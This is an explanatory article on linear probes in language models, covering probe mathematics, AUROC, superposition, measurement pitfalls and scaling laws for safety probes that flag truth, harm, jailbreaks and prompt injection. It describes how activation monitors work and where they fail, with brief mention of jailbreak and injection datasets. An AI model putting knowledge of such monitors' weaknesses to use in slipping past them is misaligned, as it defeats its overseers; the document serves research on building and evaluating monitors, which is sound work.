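# How linear probe accuracy and the best layer to probe change with model size

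## What a linear probe measures and what changes when a model grows

A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept from the numbers a neural network computes internally. In a language model, the concept might be whether a statement is true or whether a user is asking for help with something harmful. To train a probe, researchers run labelled examples through the model, record its internal numbers and fit a classifier to them, leaving the model itself unchanged. Running a probe takes very little compute, so developers use probes to monitor language models in real time. Much of the research on probes uses small and mid-sized models, and how far the results hold for the largest ones is an open question.

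The name goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), in which Alain and Bengio compared their classifiers to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They studied image classifiers and fitted a probe at each layer to predict the same object classes as the network's own output. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, the probes' classification error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last layer they probed, with one tiny reversal on the way. Later layers can only rearrange or lose the information about the image that earlier layers pass on, so the error fell because the classes became easier for a linear classifier to extract, not because the network gained information. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion beside the same picture in hexadecimal code, which contains all the information but is much harder for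 a person to recognize as a lion.

Language researchers had started similar work a little earlier. Belinkov's (2021) critical survey, *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on word embeddings (fixed vectors that represent words) to predict grammatical and semantic properties.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Neither part replaces the token's vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running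 vector the residual stream. After layer *l* it is just the starting vector plus everything that the layers so far have added:

h(l) = h(0) + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer l

An activation is this vector *h* for one token at one layer, and its number of entries is the model's width. A model with 24 layers and a width of 896 computes 24 activations of 896 numbers each for every token. A 100-token prompt yields 2,400 activations, and the person building a probe has to choose which to use.

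Linear probes are often applied at the last token of the prompt, because attention lets that position draw on all the text before it. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026), a study from the University of Washington and the AI company Anthropic, uses a last-token probe. In the Qwen2.5 models, this token is a newline in the chat template, after the statement that the probe classifies.

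### The weighted sum

A linear probe gives each activation a score:

score = w · h + b

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each entry of *h*, and *b* is a constant. Suppose an activation had only three entries, h = (2, −1, 0.5), and the probe had w = (0.5, 1, −2) and b = 0.3. The score would be 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.3 = −0.7, which is negative, so the probe would classify the activation as "no". The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability of "yes", here about 0.33. One can also picture *w* as an arrow in the space of possible activations. The further an activation lies along the arrow, the higher its score, which is why researchers speak of a concept direction.

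There are two usual ways to get *w*. Logistic regression searches for the weights and constant that minimise the following sum over the labelled examples, where *y* is +1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one:

sum of log(1 + exp(−y · score)) + λ‖w‖²

The first term shrinks as scores move to the correct side of zero. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate probe of this form at every layer of four language models to predict what kind of outside help a user's query would need.

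A mean-difference probe computes *w* without a search, by subtracting the average activation of the negative examples from the average activation of the positive ones. If true statements average (3, 1) and false ones average (1, 1), then *w* = (2, 0), and setting *b* = −4 puts the threshold halfway between the two averages. This method computes each entry of *w* separately, whereas logistic regression also accounts for entries that vary together. That can make logistic regression more accurate when there are many labels, but also more prone to fitting noise when there are few.

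Some probes read more than one layer. One in Wu and Wei's study, called CC++, reads every layer and scores every token. On the 7B model, it has 100,352 weights, compared with 3,584 for the last-token probe.

### Measuring how well a probe does, and where

Many studies report AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, a probe meant to flag false statements might give three false statements scores of 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and three true ones scores of 0.9, −0.2 and −1.0. The false statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of one false and one true statement (the exception is 0.3 against 0.9), so AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

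AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. With a threshold at zero, this probe classifies five of the six statements correctly. Adding 5 to every score makes it flag all six, so accuracy drops to one half, while AUROC stays at 0.89. A probe with a good direction and a badly placed threshold can therefore have a high AUROC but accuracy no better than chance, which matters when comparing studies that report different measures.

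Probe error is 1 minus AUROC, or 0.11 in the example. It makes progress near the top of the AUROC scale easier to see. A rise in AUROC from 0.90 to 0.95 looks much bigger than a rise from 0.98 to 0.99, but each halves the error. Wu and Wei use probe error throughout and find that it falls as a power law in model size.

Researchers describe where in a model a probe works best by relative depth, the layer's number divided by the number of layers. Choo and colleagues' main model, Llama 3.1 8B, has 32 layers, so layer 14 is at 14/32, or 43.8% of depth. Layer 16 is two thirds of the way up a 24-layer model but one fifth of the way up an 80-layer one. Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) count layers from 0 in *Exploring Concept Depth*, which lowers every figure by one layer. In a 24-layer model that is about four percentage points, enough to obscure a small difference between two studies.

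### What grows within a model family

A model family is a set of models of different sizes that a developer releases together, with similar architecture and training data. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 is a convenient one because it has seven sizes, from 0.5 billion parameters (0.5B) to 72 billion. Each size comes as a base model, which has only been pre-trained, and a post-trained model, which has also been trained to follow instructions.

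| Model | Width | Layers | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 896 | 24 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 28 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 | 36 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 28 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5,120 | 48 | 79.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5,120 | 64 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8,192 | 80 | – |

The widths and layer counts up to 32B come from the *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024), which covers coding models with the same architecture. The width at 72B comes from *Tile-Level Activation Overlap for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), and the 72B layer count of 80 comes from Wu and Wei. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) gives the six smaller sizes' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many school and professional subjects.

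Depth and width grow unevenly as models in a family get larger. In Qwen2.5, the 1.5B and 7B models both have 28 layers, though the larger has about five times the parameters. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) gives their exact parameter counts as 1.54 and 7.62 billion. The extra parameters come from a wider residual stream and MLPs about twice as wide. From 14B to 32B, the width of the residual stream stays at 5,120 and the model gains 16 layers. The 3B model is deeper than the 7B model. Pythia, a family that the research group EleutherAI released for scientific study, is also uneven, with 16 layers in the 1B model and 24 in the 0.4B model.

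Larger models are also more capable. The 7B model scores almost nine points higher on MMLU than the 3B model, despite having eight fewer layers. The 0.5B and 72B models differ in width, depth and ability, so a difference between their probes could come from any of the three. The probes also differ in size. A last-token probe has 896 weights on the 0.5B model and 8,192 on the 72B model, while an all-layer probe has 21,504 and 655,360.

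### Why a probe does not fit a second model

A last-token probe from the 0.5B model has 896 weights, but an activation in the 72B model has 8,192 entries, so the dot product w · h is undefined. Padding the probe with 7,296 zeros would make the product computable but meaningless, because the first 896 entries in the large model have no particular connection to the 896 in the small one.

The 14B and 32B models have the same width, so a probe from one has the right number of weights for the other, but it may not work there because the two residual streams need not share axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis. Rotating all its vectors, and the matrices that interact with it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, but a probe trained before the rotation could fail. Suppose that activations have two entries and true statements lie at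 (1, 0), which a probe with w = (1, 0) scores at 1. After a 90-degree rotation, true statements lie at (0, 1), and the old probe scores them at 0. There is no reason to expect two separately trained models to have the same orientation. Probing the larger model therefore requires either training a new probe on it or fitting a map between the two activation spaces and using that map to convert the old probe.

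### Accuracy, location and transfer

As models in a family grow, does the accuracy of a freshly trained probe keep rising? Does the best layer stay at the same relative depth? Does a direction found in a small model work in a large one, given a map between the two models?

A probe's accuracy doesn't determine which layer is best to probe. Choo and colleagues give an example from Llama 3.1 8B, where one probe predicts whether a query needs outside information and another predicts whether it needs calculation or similar processing. Both reach 97.28% accuracy on the test set, but the best layer is 14 for the first and 7 for the second. If the best layers for two equally readable concepts can be that far apart in one model, then equal or rising accuracy across model sizes is weak evidence of where to probe.

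The depth of the best layer also doesn't show whether a probe will transfer between models. Two models might both be best probed at 70% of depth and still represent the concept along unrelated directions. A transferred probe might fail in a large model because the mapping between the models' activations is poor, while a probe trained from scratch in that model does very well. High accuracy at every size would also be compatible with each model having its own direction for the concept, with nothing useful to transfer.

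### Readable and used

High probe accuracy shows that a concept can be read from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov attributes this gap to separate training. The model is trained first on its own task, and the probe is then trained on another, with no link back to the model's outputs. Some of what probes detect does not depend on the model having learned anything. When Alain and Bengio probed an untrained digit-recognition network, its random layers alone reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

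A probe can also succeed by detecting something that correlates with the property it is meant to measure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, gives the example of part of speech, which correlates with word frequency, so a probe for part of speech may be detecting frequency instead. The survey adds that later layers may never use the probed property.

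This may be tolerable for a monitor, which only needs the correlation to hold on the inputs it receives. It is a more serious problem for a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour, because the vector works only if the later layers respond to it.

To find out whether a model uses a concept, researchers change its activations and look at the effect on its output. The early experiments in Belinkov's survey gave conflicting results. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for singular and plural subjects to adjust a language model's activations, and the model got better at making verbs agree. Elazar and colleagues trained linear probes for properties such as part of speech and deleted each direction they found. Removing a property that was easy to probe did not necessarily do much harm to word prediction.

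*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) offers a partial explanation for probes fitted by ordinary least squares, with no penalty on the weights. In any finite sample, even a direction that the model ignores will correlate slightly with the label. Least squares divides the covariance by the variance along the direction, so a chance covariance of 0.001 over a variance of 0.001 gets a weight of 1, while a real signal with a covariance of 0.5 and a variance of 1 gets only 0.5. Adding a ridge penalty of 0.1 to each variance before the division cuts the spurious weight to about 0.01 and leaves the real one at 0.45. In the paper's experiments, the unpenalised probes decoded their target along directions that failed the intervention test, while ridge probes, with the penalty chosen by intervention, mostly passed. On a toy transformer the failure persisted with exhaustive training data, so sampling noise is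 probably not the only cause.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe each activation with only a few of many possible features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped the output far more often than removing the same number that mattered only to the probe. Many of the features a probe uses seem to be by-products that correlate with the concept.

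*Refit the Probe* (2026) deletes the probe's own direction, trains a new probe on what remains, and finds that the information is still there. An unchanged output after such a deletion therefore does not prove that the model does not use the concept. In every pretrained model the paper tests, probe accuracy peaks several layers later than the point where deletion does the most damage, so the best layer to probe is a poor guide to where the model relies on the concept. The best layer may not even be well defined, because when accuracy is at its ceiling across many layers, the choice among them depends on how the software breaks ties.

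## Why larger models might be easier to probe, and how measurement can imitate or hide the effect

Concepts might be easier to probe in larger models because a wider residual stream leaves more room to keep them apart, because a more capable model may have learned them better, or because large models may arrange their activations differently from small ones. But the way researchers evaluate probes can create an apparent gain from size or hide a real one.

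### More room for each concept

A model with 896-dimensional activations can fit only 896 directions at right angles to one another, and it has to represent far more concepts than that. Superposition is the idea that models get around this limit by giving concepts directions that overlap slightly. A probe that reads one direction then also picks up a little of every other concept present.

The overlap shrinks as width grows. Two random unit vectors in *m* dimensions have a squared dot product of 1/*m* on average, which is about 0.0011 at the width of Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.00012 at the width of the 72B model. Suppose a concept adds 1 to the score along its own direction, and each example also contains 1,000 other concepts of the same strength in random directions. Their combined noise has a variance of 1,000/*m*, so a probe along the concept's direction would reach an AUROC of about 0.75 at the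 smaller width and 0.98 at the larger. Real concepts do not lie in random directions, and training can reduce a probe's overlap with the concepts that interfere most, so the real gain could be quite different.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) trained a toy network to compress many features into a smaller number of dimensions, *m*, and then recover them. When pushed towards weak superposition, the network kept the most frequent features and dropped the rest. Under strong superposition it kept all of them, and its loss fell as 1/*m* for a wide range of feature frequencies. Under weak superposition, a probe would be unable to read a rare concept until the model was wide enough to include it, while under strong superposition every concept would gradually become easier to read as the model widened.

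Liu and colleagues then studied OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia models with about 100M to 70B parameters. They treated each token as a feature and used its vector in the output head, the matrix that turns the final activation into a score for every possible next token. The squared overlaps fell roughly as 1/*m*, and the part of the loss that depends on size fell as width to the power −0.91 (±0.04), which points to strong superposition. But they measured token vectors and next-token loss, while most probes read activations well before the output head. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, similarly objects that the match supports one interpretation of the output head but doesn't identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network.

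Wu and Wei come closest to testing this on probes. They compared how well different measures of model size predict the error of an all-layer probe on a model left out of the fit. Across six tasks and five model families, predictions from width typically missed the logarithm of the error by 0.219, about the same as predictions from parameter count (0.216) and less than those from the number of layers (0.295). We would expect this if width mattered, but width and parameter count rise together, so the comparison doesn't show which is responsible.

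Overlap explains the size of the gain less well. In Qwen2.5, width grows as parameters to the power 0.44, so if probe error fell as 1/width, it would fall as parameters to the power −0.44 on every task. The fitted exponents are −0.41 for spotting harmful requests, −0.22 for judging whether statements are true and −0.16 for policy violations. Overlap also can't explain a gain between two models of the same width. Qwen2.5-14B and 32B are both 5,120 wide, but reducing the error on jailbreaks to 0.10 takes about 96,000 labels with the 14B model and 29,000 with the 32B model. This comparison is confounded because the all-layer probe reads 16 more layers in the larger model.

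Liu and colleagues observe that developers going from 70B to 700B parameters seem to have added mostly depth rather than width. If probes improve mainly because wider models have less overlap, the gains might slow in the largest models.

### Better-learned concepts

A larger model might be easier to probe because it has learned more facts. A probe for false statements can't do well on facts the model never learned, however many dimensions the model's activations have.

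One way to test this is to hold model size fixed and vary the amount of training, as Wu and Wei did with last-token probes on the released intermediate checkpoints of OLMo-3 models. On the 7B model, probe error for truth fell from 0.286 after 10,000 training steps to 0.151 at the end of the first stage of pre-training, and to 0.111 in the released base model. On the 32B model, it fell from 0.177 after 15,000 steps to 0.072. Within each model, width, depth and the number of probe weights stayed the same, so they can't explain the improvement. But training might have changed how each model arranges its concepts, as well as how many it has learned.

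Another of their results suggests that knowing more facts isn't the whole explanation. Their sycophancy dataset, in which an assistant agrees with a user's true or false claim, contains only facts that the post-trained Qwen2.5-0.5B judged correctly in both versions. Even so, probe error fell faster with size than on the unfiltered truth dataset, with an exponent of −0.41 against −0.22. Some of the 0.5B model's correct judgements will have been lucky guesses, but even facts the small model knows seem easier to probe in larger models. A sharper test would compare facts about famous subjects with facts about obscure ones, where larger models should have the biggest advantage in knowledge.

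### Activations organised for prediction

In *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction*, Xu studied seven Pythia models from 70M to 6.9B parameters and three models from other families. Xu measured whether the distances between a layer's activations align more with the directions that the output head reads than with random directions. At intermediate layers, they did. During training, models with a width of 1,024 or less gradually lost this alignment in their late layers, even as their loss kept improving, while models with a width of 2,048 or more kept it. Xu traced the decline to a few dominant directions that had drifted away from those the output head reads. Removing these dominant directions restored the alignment, so they had only hidden the underlying structure.

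Masking of this kind would not necessarily hurt a probe. A few dominant directions can largely determine a measure of distance, but a linear probe can give them little weight. If they did hurt probing, the last layers of small models should be especially bad places to probe. Wu and Wei's results on Qwen2.5 fit this loosely. The last layer's error exceeds the best layer's by 0.084 at 0.5B, 0.056 at 3B and 0.018 at 72B. But errors are smaller throughout the larger models, and the gap keeps shrinking well above the width at which Xu's models stopped losing their alignment.

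Xu has since rewritten the paper. The abstract of the new version, *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026), no longer mentions the effect of scale. It also states that comparing activations by distance can miss differences that change a model's prediction, which weakens the case for the earlier measure. This explanation has the least support of the three so far.

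### More weights in the probe

A last-token probe on Qwen2.5-72B has about nine times as many weights as one on the 0.5B model, so it can memorise more. A linear classifier with *d* weights and a constant can fit any labels on *d* + 1 examples, unless they all lie on one hyperplane. The probe on the 72B model could therefore fit random labels on 8,193 examples perfectly, and the one on the 0.5B model on only 897. Memorised labels don't help on new examples unless those examples share something with the old ones. In language data they often do, because the same words and names appear in both the training set and the test set.

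Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary got a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe could predict them only by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the part-of-speech accuracy minus the control-task accuracy.

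| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, squeezed through 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes are almost equally accurate on the real task but differ widely in how much they can memorise. Training on fewer examples and penalising large weights also raised selectivity. Taking memorisation into account can reverse a comparison between layers. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). A comparison between two model sizes could reverse in the same way.

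Control tasks are harder to interpret when the model changes as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on a control task was substantially lower for a randomly initialised model than for a trained one. Success on a control task therefore depends partly on the activations. If word identity is easier to read from a larger model's activations, the probe will do better on random tags too, and selectivity could fall even though nothing is wrong with the probe's accuracy on the real task.

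A more direct safeguard is to keep test words out of the training set, but this works only if there are enough words to train on. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, probed 16 models from 0.6B to 14B parameters for properties of a word's spelling. In an early trial with about 100 words, split at random, a probe on Qwen3-8B found a word's most frequent letter with 100% accuracy. When they held out the test words, accuracy fell to 35.8%, barely above the 30.9% from always guessing the most common answer. The probe had memorised the words in the first test and had too few to learn from in the second. With 6,000 words and the test words still held out, accuracy was 84.5%, against 25.6% for guessing.

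Wu and Wei ran no control tasks, but several of their results make extra weights an unlikely explanation for their gains. Replacing the linear probe with an MLP of 256 hidden units on the same layer changed AUROC by −0.001 on average across 13 models, with a million labels. The larger probes also needed fewer labels, whereas extra weights would normally make a probe need more. To get halfway from chance to its error floor, a last-token probe needed about 1,800 labels on the 0.5B model and 15 on the 72B model. Their truth dataset also keeps whole relations, such as who is married to whom, out of training, which limits how much memorisation could help.

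### More layers to choose from

Many studies probe every layer and report the best one. Some of that layer's lead is due to chance, and chance adds more when there are more layers to choose from. Suppose that every layer is equally good and that each measured accuracy has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of 24 layers will then look about 0.039 better than it is, and the best of 80 about 0.049 better. The deeper model would appear to gain one percentage point from its depth alone. Neighbouring layers in real models give similar results, so the actual bias should be smaller.

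Acharya and colleagues measured how much choosing the best layer on the test data raises reported accuracy. They divided their words into three groups and, for each test group, chose the layer that did best on the other two (held-out layer selection). Taking the highest accuracy over all layers instead gave figures that were 0.001 to 0.019 higher, depending on the task, and the excess did not tend to grow with model depth.

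The last finding is less reassuring than it sounds, because they probed 12 evenly spaced layers in every model, so deeper models had no extra layers to choose from. Their preliminary runs are more informative because they probed every fourth layer and used the best one, which gave deeper models more options. Switching to the final method changed average accuracy by between −0.021 and +0.004, depending on the task. Their layer selection also had some leakage, because the probes used to choose the layer for a test group had been partly trained on that group. Still, 0.02 is a reasonable guess at how much layer selection can distort this kind of comparison, which could matter in a study that reports a gain of one or two points between a 7B and a 14B model.

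It matters much less for Wu and Wei. The layer for their last-token probe comes from the same five relative depths at every model size (eight in Gemma-4). They also compared three pairs of models that differ in size but have the same number of layers, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B. The last-token probe had a lower error on the larger model in all 18 combinations of pair and task, by about 40% on average.

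### Scores near the ceiling

AUROC cannot go above 1, so steady progress looks as if it is levelling off. Wu and Wei's fit for truth on Qwen2.5 is

probe error = 0.147 × *N*^(−0.216)

where *N* is the number of parameters in billions. Every doubling of size cuts the error by 14%. Going from 0.5B to 1B would raise AUROC by about 0.024, whereas going from 36B to 72B would raise it by only 0.009. On a plot of AUROC against size, probes on the largest models would seem to have almost stopped improving.

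The ceiling can also create a trend. Acharya and colleagues compared each probe's accuracy with that of the model's own answers to the same question. For the last letter of a word, the probe's lead shrank from 0.424 in the smallest models to 0.013 in the largest, and the correlation between lead and model size was −0.81. But the probe's accuracy was already 0.99 to 1.00 in the largest models, so its lead could only shrink as the models' answers improved. The researchers repeated the analysis on the logit scale, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), on which going from 0.98 to 0.99 counts as much as going from 0.50 to 0.67. The correlation weakened to −0.31 and was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.24), so they dropped the claim that larger models are better at expressing what their activations contain.

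Neither the logit scale nor probe error can recover information that the labels don't contain. If 2% of the labels in each class are wrong, a detector that classifies every example correctly will have an AUROC of only 0.98. Two models that differ in how well they represent the concept could both have that score. Label errors are a plausible reason why policy violations, where Wu and Wei's labels are probably noisiest, show the slowest improvement with size.

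### Data that is too easy

Wu and Wei first probed 26 public safety datasets on Qwen2.5-7B and found most of them unsuitable for studying scale. On 14 of them, they could also score a bag-of-words classifier, which uses no language model and relies only on which words and two-word phrases a text contains. Its AUROC was between 0.70 and 1.00 on all 14.

The all-layer probe's scores had little room to rise. With 32 labels it reached 0.90 or more on 7 of the 14 datasets, and with all the labels it scored between 0.898 and 1.000 on every one. If a probe on a 7B model already scores 0.99 because harmful requests contain words such as "bomb", a probe on a 70B model can barely score higher, even if the larger model understands requests better. Equal scores across sizes on such data are therefore weak evidence that size doesn't matter. To leave room for improvement, Wu and Wei built six datasets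 of minimal pairs, in which the two examples share most of their words.

Word-level shortcuts can be hard to remove. Acharya and colleagues tested whether models represent how often a given letter occurs in a word. They first sampled words so that each count was well represented, but a letter can occur three times only in a fairly long word, so length alone predicted the count 43.9% of the time, compared with 31.1% for always guessing the most common count. Balancing length was not enough, because the queried letter (often *e* when the count was three) and the number of repeated letters also helped predict the count. A predictor given only the word still reached 61%. After they balanced these too, its accuracy fell to 40.4%. Probes beat the word-only predictor on only 2 of the 16 models in the original task but on 14 in the redesigned one, which shows that the faulty data had hidden a signal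 present in most of the models.

### What a sound comparison needs

A comparison of model sizes needs a dataset on which probe accuracy is clearly above chance for the smallest model and clearly below the ceiling for the largest. It also needs a word-only baseline on the same examples. Researchers should choose the best layer from the same number of candidates at every size, using examples outside the test set. Plotting the logarithm of probe error, or the logit of accuracy, keeps gains near the ceiling visible.

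Two neighbouring model sizes are not enough to estimate how fast probe error falls with size. When Wu and Wei fitted their truth results for pairs of adjacent Qwen2.5 models, the exponent, with its sign reversed so that positive values mean falling error, ranged from −0.08, a slight worsening, to 0.57. Fits to four consecutive sizes, spanning roughly a factor of ten or more in parameters, gave 0.17 to 0.25, close to the 0.22 for all seven.

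It also helps to check that the code reads the right token in every model. Acharya and colleagues' first version did not account for Gemma-2 padding short prompts on the left, so Gemma-2-9B appeared to name a word's first letter correctly only 9.8% of the time, when its real accuracy was 100%.

| Check | Wu and Wei | Acharya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Equal choice of layers within a family | Five relative depths (eight in Gemma-4), last-token probe | 12 evenly spaced layers |
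| Word-only baseline | Bag of words | Best of several predictors |
| Kept out of training | Whole relations or whole pairs, depending on the dataset | Test words |
| Scale used near the ceiling | Logarithm of probe error | Logit, when comparing probes with answers |
| Widest range of sizes in one family | 147-fold | About 13-fold |
| Random-label control | None | None |

Adding the missing control would take little extra work. Researchers could take a dataset of factual statements, give each subject a random label that stays the same in every statement about it, and test whether probes on larger models predict these labels better on statements not used to train the probes. Running the same test on an untrained copy of each model would help separate the effect of a wider probe's extra capacity from the effect of what the larger model has learned.

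## Sweeps over model size with up to a million labels

Wu and Wei varied model size, task and number of labels together, whereas earlier probe studies had not varied all three at once. They probed 20 base models with 0.5B to 72B parameters from five families: Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Gemma-4, Ministral-3 and OLMo-3. For each model and each of six tasks, they trained a last-token probe and an all-layer probe on ten different numbers of labels, from 32 to a million, with three random draws of the training examples each time. They summarise the results in two formulas, a size law and a much rougher label law. Probe error falls with model size in every family and on every task, but at widely varying rates.

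### Six datasets of minimal pairs

Every dataset has at least a million training examples and 36,000 test examples, all in minimal pairs.

| Dataset | Same in both examples | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Subject and relation | The answer, true or false |
| Sycophancy | The assistant's agreement | The user's claim, true or false |
| Policy violation | A request, usually with a model's reply | The policy clause shown with it |
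| General harm | Much of the request's wording | The words that make it harmful or harmless |
| Jailbreak | A jailbreak prompt or an encoding | The request inside it |
| Prompt injection | An e-mail, web page or other data an agent reads | The request inside it |

The truth dataset consists of short statements made from facts in Wikidata5M, a public database. In one pair, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps" is false. The false answer is always the right answer for some other subject, so a probe gains little from learning which answers tend to be false.

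Some shortcuts remain in the test set. For example, one false statement gives Genichi Kawakami's first name as Angelo, which looks wrong even to someone who has never heard of him. On statements about given names, a classifier given one statement at a time reaches an AUROC of 0.85. Wu and Wei noticed this but did not change the test set.

Anthropic's model Claude wrote both requests in each pair of the general harm dataset, starting from public collections of harmful requests. In one pair, the harmful request is about which home printer makes passable "twenty pound notes", and the harmless one is about "stage money notes". The median pair differs by seven words. A label check flagged at least one request in 5.26% of pairs, mostly because the supposedly harmful one seemed too mild or unclear. These pairs stayed in the dataset.

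If one label in every flagged pair were wrong, a perfect detector of harm would have a probe error of about 0.026. The size law predicts an error of 0.009 on Qwen2.5-72B, and the measured error is within 0.012 of that, so it is at most 0.021. Either most of the flagged labels are right, or the probe is partly detecting something other than harm, such as a difference in how Claude writes the two kinds of request. The jailbreak and prompt injection datasets mostly reuse these requests, so the same doubt applies to three of the six tasks.

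### The size law

With a million labels, the all-layer probe's error on truth falls from 0.18 on Qwen2.5-0.5B to 0.056 on the 72B model. When Wu and Wei plotted the logarithm of the error against the logarithm of the number of parameters, the seven models lay close to a straight line:

log E = log A − α log N

Taking exponentials of both sides turns the line into a power law:

E(N) = A × N^(−α)

Here *N* is the number of parameters in billions, *A* is the error the line gives at one billion parameters, and α is the steepness of the fall. The smallest and largest models alone would give α = log(0.18/0.056) / log(72.7/0.49), or about 0.23. A least-squares fit to all seven gives A = 0.147 and α = 0.216, with a standard error of 0.02 on α. The fitted errors at three of the sizes are:

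- 0.5B: 0.147 × 0.49^(−0.216) = 0.171
- 7B: 0.147 × 7.62^(−0.216) = 0.095
- 72B: 0.147 × 72.7^(−0.216) = 0.058

The law's prediction is 0.009 too low at the small end and 0.002 too high at the large end. The fit is worst in the middle. The measured error on the 7B model never drops below 0.10, although the law predicts 0.095. Every model is within 0.012 of the law's prediction.

This is steady but slow progress. At α = 0.216, halving the error takes a model about 25 times as large.

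### The label law

With very few labels, every probe is close to chance, where the error is 0.5. As labels are added, the error falls towards the model's error floor, which the size law gives as E(N). Wu and Wei write the error with *D* labels as the floor plus whatever part of the distance from chance the probe has still to cover:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × D₀ / (D + D₀)

When *D* equals D₀, the last fraction is one half, so D₀ is the number of labels a probe needs to get halfway from chance to its floor. With 9D₀ labels, a tenth of the distance remains. Wu and Wei chose this curve because it fitted better than three other one-parameter curves in nine of the ten settings they tried.

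They then fitted D₀ for each model separately. For the all-layer probe on truth, D₀ is about 8,200 labels on the 0.5B model and 240 on the 72B model, or about 34 times fewer. The error at D₀, which is half-way between 0.5 and the model's floor, is also lower on the larger model because its floor is lower. It is (0.5 + 0.171)/2, or about 0.34, on the 0.5B model and about 0.28 on the 72B model.

On a log-log plot, D₀ falls with model size with a slope of −0.51 (standard error 0.15). Wu and Wei rounded this to −1/2 and replaced the seven values of D₀ with a single constant, D₀ = B/√N, which gives the label law:

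E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

For truth on Qwen2.5, B is 3,427. The last fraction depends on the number of labels (D) and model size (N) only through D√N, so a model four times as large gets the same fraction of the way to its own floor as the smaller model would with twice as many labels.

| Qwen2.5 model | Floor from the size law | Half-way labels, fitted to each model | Half-way labels, B/√N | Labels to reach an error of 0.15, measured |
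|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.171 | 8,177 | 4,900 | Not reached |
| 1.5B | 0.134 | 2,036 | 2,760 | 200,000 |
| 3B | 0.115 | 975 | 1,950 | 8,500 |
| 7B | 0.095 | 2,132 | 1,240 | 16,000 |
| 14B | 0.082 | 846 | 890 | 3,700 |
| 32B | 0.069 | 1,356 | 600 | 6,800 |
| 72B | 0.058 | 243 | 400 | 790 |

The shared constant hides large differences between neighbouring models. The half-way point more than doubles from 3B to 7B and rises again from 14B to 32B. The 7B and 32B models also lie above the size law's line. A developer who moved from the 3B model to the 7B one would need nearly twice as many labels to reach an error of 0.15. The label law gives about 7,900 labels for the 7B model, half the measured number.

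Over all 70 combinations of model and number of labels, the typical deviation is 0.030 with the shared constant and 0.017 with a separate D₀ for each model. The largest deviation with the shared constant is 0.115, almost a quarter of the range from chance to perfect. The law is accurate enough to predict whether a probe needs hundreds or thousands of labels, but not exactly how many.

The square root also doesn't hold for every model family or task. When Wu and Wei let the exponent vary, it was 0.51 for truth on Qwen2.5, but ranged from 0.11 (Ministral-3) to 0.64 (Qwen3.5) in the other families. On Qwen2.5's other five tasks, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.40. With an exponent of 0.5, a model ten times as large needs 68% fewer labels to get half-way, but with 0.12 it needs only 24% fewer.

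Still, removing model size from the label term altogether raised the typical deviation for truth across the five families from 0.023 to 0.033. So larger models need fewer labels, but how many fewer is uncertain.

### One layer or all of them

The last-token probe follows the same size law, but its error falls more gradually as labels are added. To fit it, Wu and Wei raise both terms in the last fraction to a power *g*:

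E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B^g / (B^g + (D√N)^g)

On truth with Qwen2.5, *g* is 0.61 for the last-token probe. With ten times as many labels as it needs to get half-way, this probe still has about 20% of the distance to cover, compared with 9% for a probe with *g* = 1. But it gets half-way with far fewer labels than the all-layer probe: 99 against 2,132 on the 7B model.

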